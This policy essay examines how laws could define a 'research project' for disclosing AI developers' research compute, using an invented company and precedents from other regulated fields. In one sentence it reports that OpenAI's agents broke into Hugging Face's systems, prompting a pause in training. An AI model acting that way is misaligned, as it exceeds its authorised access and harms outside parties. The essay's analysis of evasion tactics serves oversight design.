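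A company's reported research compute can also depend on whether it pays outside providers or uses its own hardware. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the research compute figure that the Chinese developer Z.ai gave investors. They point out that it covers fees to outside providers but not the hardware Z.ai owns. Z.ai apparently relied mainly on outside providers, so the omission may have been small. But under the same accounting, a company could appear to do less research by moving work to its own hardware.

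Acme could move its synthetic data work to a subsidiary and hire a contractor to run the safety experiments. Acme's own total would then fall from 6.0×10²⁶ to 5.2×10²⁶ FLOP without any change in the research. A law that counted affiliates, as California's SB 53 does for revenue, would capture the subsidiary's work but not the contractor's. Companies also reorganise for ordinary reasons, so when a project disappears from one team's list and reappears under another name, the company may not be trying to avoid disclosure.

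### Agents that start experiments

In all the cases so far, a person at least decided to begin something. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures Anthropic published in September 2026, which show that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000.

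The 30,000 figure is a count of agents, and there is no fixed ratio between agents and experiments. Some of the agents may have been fixing code, and several may have been working on one task. The count also leaves out Anthropic's less-used platforms. Still, a company with tens of thousands of agents at work can't have a manager write a project description for each thing the agents try.

Suppose an Acme researcher tells an agent on Friday to make the data pipeline more efficient. Over the weekend the agent launches 40 small training runs, abandons 38 and combines the other two. The researcher would probably call this one task, but if each small experiment counts as a project, the agent ran 40 projects and chose the purpose of each.

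People still set the broad direction. Mint reports that in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. Claude did not identify a problem and carry the work through to deployment without human involvement in any of the areas Anthropic measured. For now, a company could define a project by the human's instruction and treat the agent's experiments as steps within it. A disclosure entry written this way would reveal less when the instruction is more general.

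Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do without human approval, including whether they may start training runs. When approval is required, a company could record the purpose of the work at that point. But Chan and colleagues warn that staff might grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought, in which case the recorded purpose would be of little use. Agents increase the number of things that could count as projects, but the paper also notes that they leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than that of human researchers.

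### Lumping and splitting

A company that wanted to reveal little could exploit the difficulty of defining a project without making a false statement. It could lump separate work into one item so that the detail disappears, or split one effort into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold.

Acme has two lines that concern research automation directly, the training of the research agent and the agents already at work. Together they use 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, or 22% of the total. Acme could list four projects:

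- foundation models, at 4.0×10²⁶ FLOP, combining pre-training, synthetic data and the small experiments
- applied post-training, at 1.0×10²⁶, combining the research agent and the assistant
- developer productivity, at 0.7×10²⁶, for the agents doing research
- safety, at 0.3×10²⁶

The figures are right and the names are fair descriptions, but a reader could not tell from them that Acme was trying to automate its researchers.

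Now suppose the law exempts any project below 10²⁵ FLOP. The research agent's post-training uses six times that. Acme could divide it into seven consecutive runs of about 8.6×10²⁴ FLOP, each starting from the previous run's final checkpoint and focusing on a different skill, such as debugging or experiment design. Each run would be exempt. The small experiments would be exempt without being divided, although together they use 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP.

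A disclosure rule's design affects whether a company prefers to lump projects together or split them up. If every project requires a form, lumping saves work and hides detail. If only large projects require one, splitting avoids the forms. If the rule sets a size threshold but doesn't define a project, a company could lump its sensitive work into one large project with a bland name and split the rest into projects below the threshold.

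Laws on other technologies have failed in similar ways. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines rules that use an easily identified term as a proxy for what the legislator cares about. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so the ban did not cover them. A 1979 treaty text named such missiles.

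A legal definition can also leave gaps that nobody planned. A 1992 American law regulated devices that copy a "digital musical recording", a term it defined to exclude recordings on computer hard drives. Its drafters expected digital tape to take over. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law didn't cover a device that took its music from a computer, which left out most of the technology that people went on to use. A definition of "project" based on how AI companies work in 2026 could become just as outdated, particularly if AI agents come to start most experiments.

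The article does not rule out using imprecise proxies in legislation. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a crude substitute for "drive safely", since some fast driving is safe and some slow driving isn't, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. A legal definition of a research project could also be crude and still work, as long as different people applying it would reach the same answer about what counts. They would not reliably do so using the ordinary meaning of "project".

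It would be hard to prove that a company had split a project to avoid disclosure, because honest research is also done in small pieces. Seven consecutive runs might be an evasion, or they might be how the team would have worked anyway. An inspector would need evidence of intent, such as an email about staying under the disclosure threshold.

### How much research falls outside the final runs

The best public estimates suggest that a substantial share of research compute goes to work outside the few giant runs that anyone can recognise, which makes the problem of defining a project matter more. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's 2024 spending, starting from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models) and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple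 years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. It combined this with the training figure into a $5 billion total for research and development, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research.

Epoch next estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the released models. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the probable number of chips, 40,000 to 100,000, by the length of the run and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated total FLOP and converted that to dollars. Denain and Wu put the total at about $500 million, 9.6% of the $5 billion.

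The two-year assumption doesn't greatly affect this. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share about 8%. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the share would be about 12%. The investor documents are a weaker point, since they date from September 2024 and relied on projections for the last quarter.

In March 2026 Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of that spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the MiniMax training figure, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. All three shares are rough, but even if any of them were off by a factor of two, final runs would still be a minority of spending.

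These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would probably differ. Denain and Wu explain that chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Some of the spending outside the final runs can still be assigned to a particular model, because it paid for trial runs in preparation for that model. A company could reasonably report those runs together with the model.

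The pre-training and post-training runs use half of Acme's research compute, a far larger share than Epoch found in OpenAI's spending. Even after accounting for idle chips, Acme's research is probably easier to divide into projects than research at real AI companies.

Looking only at final training runs can also make a company's development effort appear to shrink when it is growing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, since OpenAI's research spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

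Disclosures to investors don't solve the problem either. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion, about two-thirds of its compute bill, on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. The filing combines all of this under research and development, much as Acme would combine its work by reporting a single project.

Researchers who count projects from outside the companies have to choose their own rule. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed projects to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and found 45 in 2017 and 72 in 2020. It included any effort working towards such a system, and counted OpenAI and DeepMind as one project each, alongside groups of a few people. This is a sensible way to find out who is trying to build general AI, but it would count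 Acme as a single project.

### Efforts that companies do single out

AI companies identify particular efforts when they need to. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold until 28 August. Managers evidently knew which run this was before it started, and could delay it without stopping everything else.

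Companies probably also know a good deal about the rest of their compute. Chan and colleagues expect frontier companies to track it meticulously because they have to control costs and plan infrastructure. A pre-training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. Chan and colleagues think the main difficulty in reporting compute use is sorting the uses into categories, which companies might do differently.

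Anthropic has already sorted some of its research compute by purpose. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company called these estimates conservative and acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements. The categories are also easy to misread. Mint describes the 6% as safety work, while Ghaffary describes the same figures as safety monitoring, a much narrower activity.

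All this weakens any company's claim that its research is too entangled to report. But OpenAI singled out a training run, and it described the run's size and method, not its aim. Acme could just as easily identify its pre-training run and its two post-training runs, which together used 3.0×10²⁶ FLOP. It used the other 3.0×10²⁶ FLOP for synthetic data, small experiments, agents and safety research. Acme could tell from its records which jobs used that compute, but it could not tell which of those jobs belonged to the same project without a legal definition.

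## How other laws define a reportable research project

Several older laws require people to report research, or work much like it, item by item, so their drafters had to decide where one item ends and the next begins. They based this on a common objective, a written protocol, a product, whether one piece of work depends on another, or a list of technologies. A few of these laws have been in force for about fifty years, long enough to see how well people comply.

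### Weather modification: a common objective

Anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States must report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least ten days before starting. Most of this work is cloud seeding, in which operators release particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to get more rain or snow. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) date from 1976 and define a project as "a related series of weather modification activities having a common objective".

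This definition is about as loose as the everyday meaning of "project". An operator who seeds clouds over two valleys for the same irrigation district could call the work one project or two. The operator must report it either way, because the duty covers any "project or activity" and there is no minimum size, so splitting a project only means filling in more forms. The few exceptions cover religious ceremonies intended to change the weather and local measures such as fans that protect crops from frost.

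In the first report, the operator states the purpose of the work, who it is for, the planned dates, the equipment and chemicals, and any safety procedures, and attaches a map. Operators still at work on 1 January file an interim report with monthly totals, including the days of activity for each major purpose, the hours each type of equipment ran and the amount of each chemical released. They must file a final report within 45 days after the work ends, and a supplemental report if their plans change. Operators must also keep detailed logs for NOAA to inspect, and companies that knowingly sell seeding equipment must record who bought it. NOAA must publish as much as is practicable, except trade secrets and similar confidential information.

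On paper, this would be a good model for a public register of AI research. It covers aims, inputs and plans, and the work doesn't have to lead to a product before it counts. The number of days spent on each major purpose is a rough equivalent of the compute used for each purpose.

The records are poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, randomly sampled 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's public database. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) estimates that 78% of initial reports and 21% of interim and final reports had at least one error. About a third of initial reports had no map, and another third had an incomplete one. GAO checked whether operators had provided the required information, but not whether it was true, so the figures don't measure how many operators lied.

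Some reports were missing from the database altogether. Two operators showed GAO evidence that they had filed reports that weren't in it, and four of the ten states with recent activity had publicised work that didn't appear there either. NOAA can no longer find many of its older records. *Structured dataset of reported cloud seeding activities in the United States (2000–2025)* (2025) notes that reports from before 2000 are not on the agency's website and have not been found elsewhere.

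GAO also found reports from the same project filed under different names, and single files that contained several reports. The loose definition meant that readers couldn't reliably tell which filings belonged together, although it didn't let operators avoid filing. Readers also couldn't always add up the chemicals, because the form has no space for units. One operator could report grams and another pounds, and operators who used flares had to decide for themselves whether to report the active ingredient or the whole flare.

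NOAA barely enforces the reporting requirement. Its *Weather modification project reports* warns of fines of up to $10,000 for failing to report, but officials told GAO that the agency had never imposed one. NOAA doesn't look for missing reports, has no written guidance for reviewing the ones it gets, and has no dedicated budget for the work. Officials had heard of operators filing incorrect or incomplete reports to protect proprietary information, but had no way to confirm it.

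The form is also out of date. It has barely changed since 1974 and was evidently written for cloud seeding. The 1976 rules cover solar geoengineering, which aims to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, because they apply to any intentional change to the atmosphere. But the form asks for a map of the target area on the ground and an untreated area for comparison. A release of particles high in the atmosphere could affect the whole planet, leaving no area untreated. Only four of the 1,084 files concerned solar geoengineering, and none was labelled as such. One person couldn't find a report that was in the database and relied on news coverage instead.

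### Animal research: a defined scientific objective

The European Union's Directive 2010/63, which aims to protect animals used in science, defines a project as "a programme of work having a defined scientific objective" that involves at least one procedure. A procedure is any scientific or educational use of an animal that may cause it at least as much pain or distress as a properly inserted needle would.

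Laboratories may carry out procedures only as part of a project, and every project needs approval in advance. Even a small experiment must belong to a project with a stated aim if it crosses the needle threshold, so a laboratory can't leave such experiments off the list, as it could if the law covered only large projects.

The directive limits approval to five years but doesn't limit how many procedures a project can contain. It also requires evaluators to weigh the expected benefits against the harm to the animals, which gives laboratories a reason to be specific about their aims. A laboratory that described its aim as "understanding disease" would probably find it hard to show that the harm was justified.

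National authorities may also approve several routine projects together, as "multiple generic projects", if the same user carries them out to meet regulatory requirements, or for production or diagnosis with established methods. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) covers the EU and Norway from 2018 to 2022, when authorities approved about 15,000 projects a year. Multiple generic projects made up 3% of the total, but 42% in Slovakia and 36% in Croatia, while seven countries, including France and Sweden, had none. Malta approved two projects in the five years but reported four, because each had two purposes.

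The definition may also produce projects of different sizes in different countries. In 2022 Belgian authorities decided 1,459 applications and Dutch authorities 256. A gap this wide could mean that Dutch laboratories put more work into each project, though Belgium may simply have more animal research.

For each approved project, authorities publish an anonymous plain-language summary of its aims, the predicted harms and benefits, and the number and types of animals. *Non-technical project summaries*, on the British government's website, says these are normally the only information about British animal research projects available to the public, including members of parliament. It also reports widespread problems with their quality. Some were hard for a layperson to understand, and others didn't summarise the work well enough.

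An earlier review, *Recommendations to improve the EU non-technical summaries of animal experiments*, examined the quality of the summaries and how quickly countries published them. The EU has since introduced a standard template, a six-month deadline for publication and a searchable central database. The European Commission considers the earlier problems "largely addressed". However, Cruelty Free International's *Levels of animal suffering continue to be poorly reported* reports a later study in which fewer than half of the German and British summaries fully described the likely adverse effects on the animals. Other parts of the harm section had improved.

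Cruelty Free International campaigns against animal testing, and two of the study's authors have worked for it, so the study may use a strict standard for what counts as a full description. Still, it's plausible that researchers would be vaguest about the part of their work that reflects worst on them. A template can require them to describe that part, but they will only describe it well if someone reviews their answers critically.

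The directive requires a later assessment of some projects, covering whether they achieved their objectives and how much harm they did. Such an assessment would be useful in any research register. Around 30% of projects must undergo it, including all those that use primates or involve severe suffering. Sixteen countries have provided for updating the public summary with the results, so that readers can compare what a laboratory set out to do with what happened.

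### Clinical trials: a written protocol

American law requires the sponsors of many medical trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website run by the National Institutes of Health. The rules, in Part 11 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, define a clinical trial as a study that assigns people to treatments in advance, following a protocol, to measure the effects on their health. The protocol is the study's written plan, which specifies who can take part, what they will receive and which outcomes the researchers will measure.

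The duty to register applies mainly to controlled trials of drugs, biological products and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It excludes phase 1 drug trials, which are small early studies that mostly test safety, and small feasibility studies of devices. A sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry includes the trial's purpose, design, treatments, planned size and main outcomes.

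The protocol usually determines whether research counts as one trial or several. A study at 50 hospitals under one protocol is one trial, and two protocols normally make two trials, even if the same company is testing the same drug. Because an ethics committee reviews the protocol before the trial starts, a sponsor can't easily redraw the boundaries afterwards. Platform trials fit this rule less well, since researchers add and drop treatments under a single protocol. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested more than ten COVID-19 treatments this way, but it would appear as one trial in a count of registrations.

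Results are normally due within a year after researchers collect the last data for the main outcome. A company can delay them by up to two more years if it is seeking approval for a new product or a new use of an existing one. If the FDA has not yet approved or cleared a device, the registration itself can also stay off the public site until the FDA does so. The law therefore protects commercial secrets mostly by delaying publication, while the government still has the registration.

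In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (*Lancet*, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% within the one-year deadline and for 64% by the time of the study. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials complied much more often than those with few. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day or more, but the FDA had not fined anyone.

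Compliance was poor even among taxpayer-funded trials. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that the sponsors of about half of 72 NIH-funded trials had submitted results late or not at all. Both studies looked only at registered trials, so a trial that its sponsor never registered would not have counted as a failure in either.

Leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish clinical trials that weren't registered in advance, so researchers who want to publish have a reason to register that doesn't depend on the FDA. Other disclosure duties lack this advantage, and a company that never intends to publish its AI research would have no such reason to register it.

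### The research tax credit: a product or process

Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code lets American companies claim a tax credit for some of their research spending. They must justify the claim separately for each "business component", defined as a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that the company will sell, lease, license or use in its own business. Internal software can therefore count, though most of it has to pass extra tests. A manufacturing process is a separate component from the product it makes.

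The research must aim to discover technological information that would help make a new or improved component. At least 80% of the research activities for that component must also be part of a process of experimentation, in which the company identifies an uncertainty and evaluates possible ways to resolve it. Whether a company passes this test depends heavily on how large the component is. A company that redesigned one part of an aircraft and built the rest in the usual way might fail the test for the whole aircraft but pass it for the part.

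The shrinking-back rule, in the Treasury's regulations, starts with the largest unit. If research on the whole product fails the test, the company applies the test to the most important subset of the product's elements, then to smaller subsets until one passes or none is left. In the regulations' example, a company develops a new carburettor for a motorcycle engine and modifies the engine to fit it. If the work on the engine as a whole doesn't qualify, the company can claim for the carburettor.

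Companies need detailed records to use the rule. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a claim from Little Sandy Coal, the parent of a shipyard that had designed and built new kinds of vessel. The company could not show what share of its employees' work on each vessel was experimentation, and it lacked the records to make the case for smaller parts of the vessels instead. It had a strong financial incentive to document its research but still couldn't divide the work reliably after the fact.

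The coverage rule comes from the same credit. In Section G of Form 6765, which is used to claim the credit, companies list their business components, starting with the most expensive, until the list covers 80% of qualifying research spending or reaches 50 components. For each component, they report its type, the information they were trying to discover, and how much they spent on wages, supplies, rented computers and outside contractors. The form is unusual in linking a research aim to the spending on it.

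Suppose a company spends $100 million on research. Its four largest components cost $45 million, $20 million, $10 million and $8 million, and 30 small ones share the remaining $17 million. The first three make up 75% of the spending, short of the required 80%, and the fourth brings the total to 83%, so the company lists those four and leaves out the other 30. This keeps the list short without a fixed size threshold. A company also can't keep its main work off the list by dividing it into slightly smaller pieces, because the listed components must still add up to at least 80%.

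The cap weakens this protection. If the same company divided its research into 200 equal components, it would need to list 160 of them to reach 80% of its spending, but the cap would let it stop at 50, which cover only 25%. The Internal Revenue Service presumably chose the cap to limit paperwork. A company that splits its components for tax purposes has to substantiate each one, but a company that wanted to hide its research from the public would have a stronger motive to split.

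There is no good evidence yet on compliance with Section G. It was optional for tax years that began before 2026, and smaller claimants remain exempt. The returns are also confidential, so outsiders cannot check how consistently companies define their components.

### Environmental review: work that depends on other work

Courts have the most experience with deliberate splitting of projects, from disputes over environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to prepare a detailed statement on "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", covering each action's purpose, likely effects and alternatives. An agency could divide a large scheme into small pieces, which lawyers call segmentation, and claim that none was significant enough to need a statement.

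In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service planned a road through a national forest in Idaho and treated it as separate from the timber sales it would serve. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to assess the road and the sales together, because the road made no economic sense without the timber and loggers needed the road to get the timber out.

Courts have since asked whether each part of a scheme has independent utility, meaning it would be worth building even without the others. For highways and railways, they also ask whether a section runs between logical end points and whether building it would close off alternatives for the rest of the route. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), an appeals court found that a federal agency was wrong to review four upgrades to the same pipeline separately. The upgrades were physically and financially connected,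 and the company had planned and built them at overlapping times.

The European Court of Justice took a similar position in 1999, when it ruled against Ireland for exempting projects, including peat extraction, solely on the basis of size. The Irish rules did nothing to stop developers from avoiding review with several small projects whose combined effect was large.

These tests depend on how the work fits together, so a developer can't get around them by changing a project's name or budget code. But applying them takes expert judgment, and two honest people may disagree. Court decisions show that agencies sometimes split projects improperly, but they don't show how often this happens. American courts have also become more cautious about second-guessing agencies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told them to defer substantially to an agency's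 choices about the scope of a review. It held that an agency assessing a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. An AI law that relied on this kind of test would need a regulator willing to apply it, because the courts might not apply it themselves.

### Nuclear research: a list of technologies

The Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires governments to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, but the protocol also covers research that uses none.

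Article 18 defines this research by subject. It covers work specifically related to developing processes or systems for several technologies, including uranium conversion and enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and the reprocessing of used fuel. It excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", as well as medical, agricultural and several other applications.

Governments declare the location and a general description of research that they fund, authorise or control. For private research outside government control, the duty covers only enrichment, reprocessing and some waste treatment, and governments need only make every reasonable effort to find out about this research. They must also submit general ten-year plans for developing the fuel cycle, including planned research, and update their declarations every year.

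The protocol doesn't define a project. A government can describe several experiments at one laboratory in a single entry, but the IAEA can ask for more detail or request access to the site. Inspectors can also compare the entry with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. A government that combines two lines of research in one entry hides less when inspectors can visit the building where both take place.

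South Korea's experience is some evidence that the protocol works. In 2004, soon after bringing the protocol into force, the government disclosed that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. Officials said they had learned of the experiments while preparing their first declaration. South Korea should have reported the work under its older obligations because it involved nuclear material, but until then nobody had asked the institute a question that would reveal it. One disclosure by a government that chose to cooperate can't show how much research other countries leave out, and the public can't check because the declarations are confidential.

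### What carries over to AI

Most of these laws can rely on a physical boundary, which is the hardest thing to reproduce for AI. A clinical trial has participants, and researchers know when they have examined the last one. An animal experiment needs an animal, and the EU directive restricts using the same one again. A road has endpoints, and a laser laboratory has an address. Some of the definitions are vague, but these physical boundaries limit how far people can stretch them.

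AI research has few limits of this kind. Because many efforts can start from one trained model, the test of independent utility gives conflicting results. A research agent and a customer assistant built on the same base model would each be worth developing without the other, so they would count as separate projects. But neither could exist without the base model, so each would also count as part of the same project as that model. Courts rarely have to apply the test to a road that is part of many different projects.

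Excluding basic research would also leave a larger gap in AI than in nuclear technology. A physicist's theory of isotope separation is years of engineering away from a working enrichment plant. A small experiment on a new training method may look just as basic, but the company could use the result in its largest training run a few weeks later. Copying the exemption for phase 1 drug trials would create a similar gap. Regulators can leave out early drug studies because a company must run larger trials before it can sell the drug, and most of those appear on the register. An AI company can use the results of early research internally without going through a later stage that would reveal them.

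Several of these ways of defining a project don't depend on a physical boundary. The EU's rule that every procedure must belong to a project could apply to computing jobs, since companies already log them. The tax credit's coverage rule needs only a total and a way to rank the items. A description written in advance, like a trial protocol, would make it harder for a company to rename its work later, and a retrospective assessment would identify aims that changed during the project.

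Compliance seems to depend at least as much on enforcement as on the definition. European laboratories can't legally begin a project until an authority has approved it, which probably makes the list of projects fairly complete. American cloud seeders have a broad duty to report projects of any size, but no one checks whether they have filed, and the records have large gaps. Frontier AI should be easier to supervise in one respect, because fewer companies would have to file. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 rule to cover at most 15 companies, so a small staff could read every filing and ask about the ones that looked wrong.

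Those officials could read every filing and still not know whether two companies had divided similar work into projects in the same way. For them to know, the law would have to define where one project ends and another begins, because the technology has no such boundary. The law would also need a rule for which filing counts the training of a model that many projects share.

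## Four ways to define the unit, and what each would reveal

A legislator could define the unit of a research register as a model and everything that goes into it, as whatever the company's leadership budgets and reviews, as a fixed category of activity, or as the whole company with a list of its largest efforts. The invented company Acme would file a different report under each definition.

In units of 10²⁶ FLOP, Acme used 6.0 in the quarter: 2.0 on a pre-training run, 1.5 on 3,000 small experiments, 0.7 on AI agents doing research, 0.6 on post-training for a research agent, 0.5 on synthetic data, 0.4 on post-training for an assistant and 0.3 on safety research.

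### A model and everything that feeds it

A clause could follow a model's lineage, meaning the training it descends from and the models that descend from it:

> A developer shall file a report on each model whose training includes a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The report shall cover that run and all later training that starts from its results.

The first sentence alone sets a simple run threshold, which only Acme's pre-training run exceeds. That run accounts for 2.0 out of 6.0, or 33%, of research compute. The second sentence adds both post-training branches, bringing the total to 3.0, or 50%. If the clause also covered the synthetic data used in training, the total would be 3.5, or 58%.

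A broader definition could cover everything that helped to make the model. Adding the small experiments would raise the share to 83%, and adding the agents would raise it to 95%. Acme would then be reporting nearly all its research as one unit, and a reader would learn little beyond the total.

European law already has a rule of this kind for models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. Acme's base model, research agent and assistant would therefore count as one model. The AI Act's recitals also count synthetic data generation towards training compute, so the unit would come to about 3.5. The small experiments before the large run fall outside the unit.

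Under a separate test in the guidelines, another company that changes the model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

This test wouldn't suit a research register, even if a law extended it to a company's own changes. The research agent's post-training took 0.6, less than a third of Acme's pre-training run (0.67), so the agent would not get its own entry. Real post-training may fall even further short. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that post-training took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, or at most a quarter of the compute used for pre-training.

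A company could break the lineage by distillation. If Acme trained a fresh model to imitate its research agent, the new model would inherit none of the agent's parameters, so the clause wouldn't connect the two. The law could fix this by counting a model as a descendant of any model whose outputs it learned from. If the law used a fraction such as a third, it would also have to add up successive changes, or Acme could make two changes of 0.6 and report neither.

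Some connections between models are harder to settle. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a large model that discovers a better architecture (the basic design of a neural network), which the company then uses in a model too small to meet the threshold. They ask whether the small model should be covered because of where its design came from, and whether every model that follows from it should be covered too. They think such questions have too many plausible answers, so two states with the same threshold could cover different models. A register could avoid part of the problem by having companies name the models that contributed to each new one, without treating them all as a single unit.

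Lineage is a good basis for a definition because two engineers looking at the same checkpoints would usually agree on which model came from which. But if half of Acme's experiments concerned research automation, a report based on lineage would not show this.

### Whatever leadership budgets and reviews

A different clause would use the units that the company already uses to run itself:

> A developer shall report each research effort to which its senior leadership allocated compute or staff during the quarter, or whose progress senior leadership regularly reviewed, under the name and description the developer uses internally.

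American accounting rules define the segments of a public company in a similar way. A company reports separately on the parts of its business whose results its top decision-maker regularly reviews. This spares the company from inventing units for the regulator and shows readers roughly the same divisions that managers see.

AI companies do seem to keep such records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares documented workweeks across the company's major research areas and reports that those for safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. That question would make little sense if teams had no compute of their own. OpenAI's leadership may not review the work in the same units, but someone probably decides how much compute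 each team gets.

For Acme, this clause would cover all 6.0, because all the compute comes out of someone's budget. How much a reader learned would depend on how Acme divides that budget. If Acme's leadership reviews a research automation programme, the programme would appear as one entry of 1.3, covering the research agent's post-training and the agents already at work. If Acme budgets by department, the filing could be the uninformative list of foundation models, applied post-training, developer productivity and safety. A company that wanted privacy would therefore have a reason to reorganise.

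Something like this happened in accounting. Amazon began selling cloud computing in 2006 but didn't report it as a separate segment until 2015. Investors knew the business existed, but for years they had to guess how profitable it was.

A legislator could repair the clause by requiring the company to report the smallest units that leadership decides on, and to keep the budget papers and slides that leadership saw so that a regulator could compare them with the filing. After a reorganisation, the company would refile the previous quarter under the new divisions so that readers could still follow the work. An executive could still hide a sensitive programme by keeping it out of the slides and asking for updates by phone. But leaders who want to know what a large programme costs will probably need a budget line for it, so hiding it would make the company harder to run.

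No amount of record-keeping would make the filings comparable, though, since one company's programme may be the size of another's department.

### Fixed categories of activity

A law could instead give every company the same headings:

> Each quarter, a developer shall report the compute it used in each category of research listed in this Act, and the share of that compute devoted to work that AI systems did autonomously.

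This clause simplifies a proposal in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. The proposal borrows its timetable from the rules for listed companies, which file quarterly reports and prompt notices of important events. AI developers would report every quarter on the automation of their research, across four broad categories, and file a notice within four business days of discovering a material change. Filings would be confidential, with a public summary for one category.

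Congress would write the four categories into the statute, while a regulator would decide subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the filings to use figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work in each category. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work their AI systems had done, but only as a supplement.

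The blueprint names only one of the categories, safety, evaluation and oversight. To apply the idea to Acme, suppose the other three categories are pre-training and data, post-training, and experiments and research engineering:

| Category | FLOP (×10²⁶) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and data | 2.5 | 42% |
| Post-training | 1.0 | 17% |
| Experiments and research engineering, including agents | 2.2 | 37% |
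| Safety, evaluation and oversight | 0.3 | 5% |

The categories account for everything, and a reader could compare the figures with a rival's or with Acme's from a year earlier. But the research agent and the assistant fall under the same heading, so the table doesn't show that Acme is building a system to replace its researchers.

The share of autonomous work would give a better hint, if the law said how to calculate it. Running the agents takes 0.7, or 12% of Acme's research compute. If the agents also launched half of the small experiments, those used another 0.75, which brings the share to 24%. If an agent monitored the pre-training run without help, Acme could count that run too, and the share would pass 50%. The last case is plausible, since OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching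 them. A regulator could ask for separate figures for the compute that runs the agents and the compute they direct.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would also have companies report how well people oversee the automated work. Companies would say whether people can and do step in before the results enter the wider research process, whether the volume and speed of the work leave time to assess each action, whether the supervisor has enough information, and whether the review process gives people real control over decisions. They would support these answers with figures such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

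The share of outputs that a researcher has checked depends on what counts as an output. Acme's agent launched 40 training runs over a weekend and combined two of them. A researcher who checked only those two checked 5% of the runs but 100% of the results that Acme kept.

Acme could game fixed categories by moving work between them. If a third of the compute for the research agent's post-training went to grading its attempts at experiments, Acme could call the grading "evaluation" and raise its safety share from 5% to 8%. The temptation would be strongest for the safety category, because only that category has public summaries. It would help to have a tie-break rule, such as counting work as safety only if it does not also make a model more capable, but staff would still have to judge which work met that test. A subcategory for systems meant to do AI research would separate the agent from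 the assistant, and under the blueprint the regulator could add it without going back to Congress.

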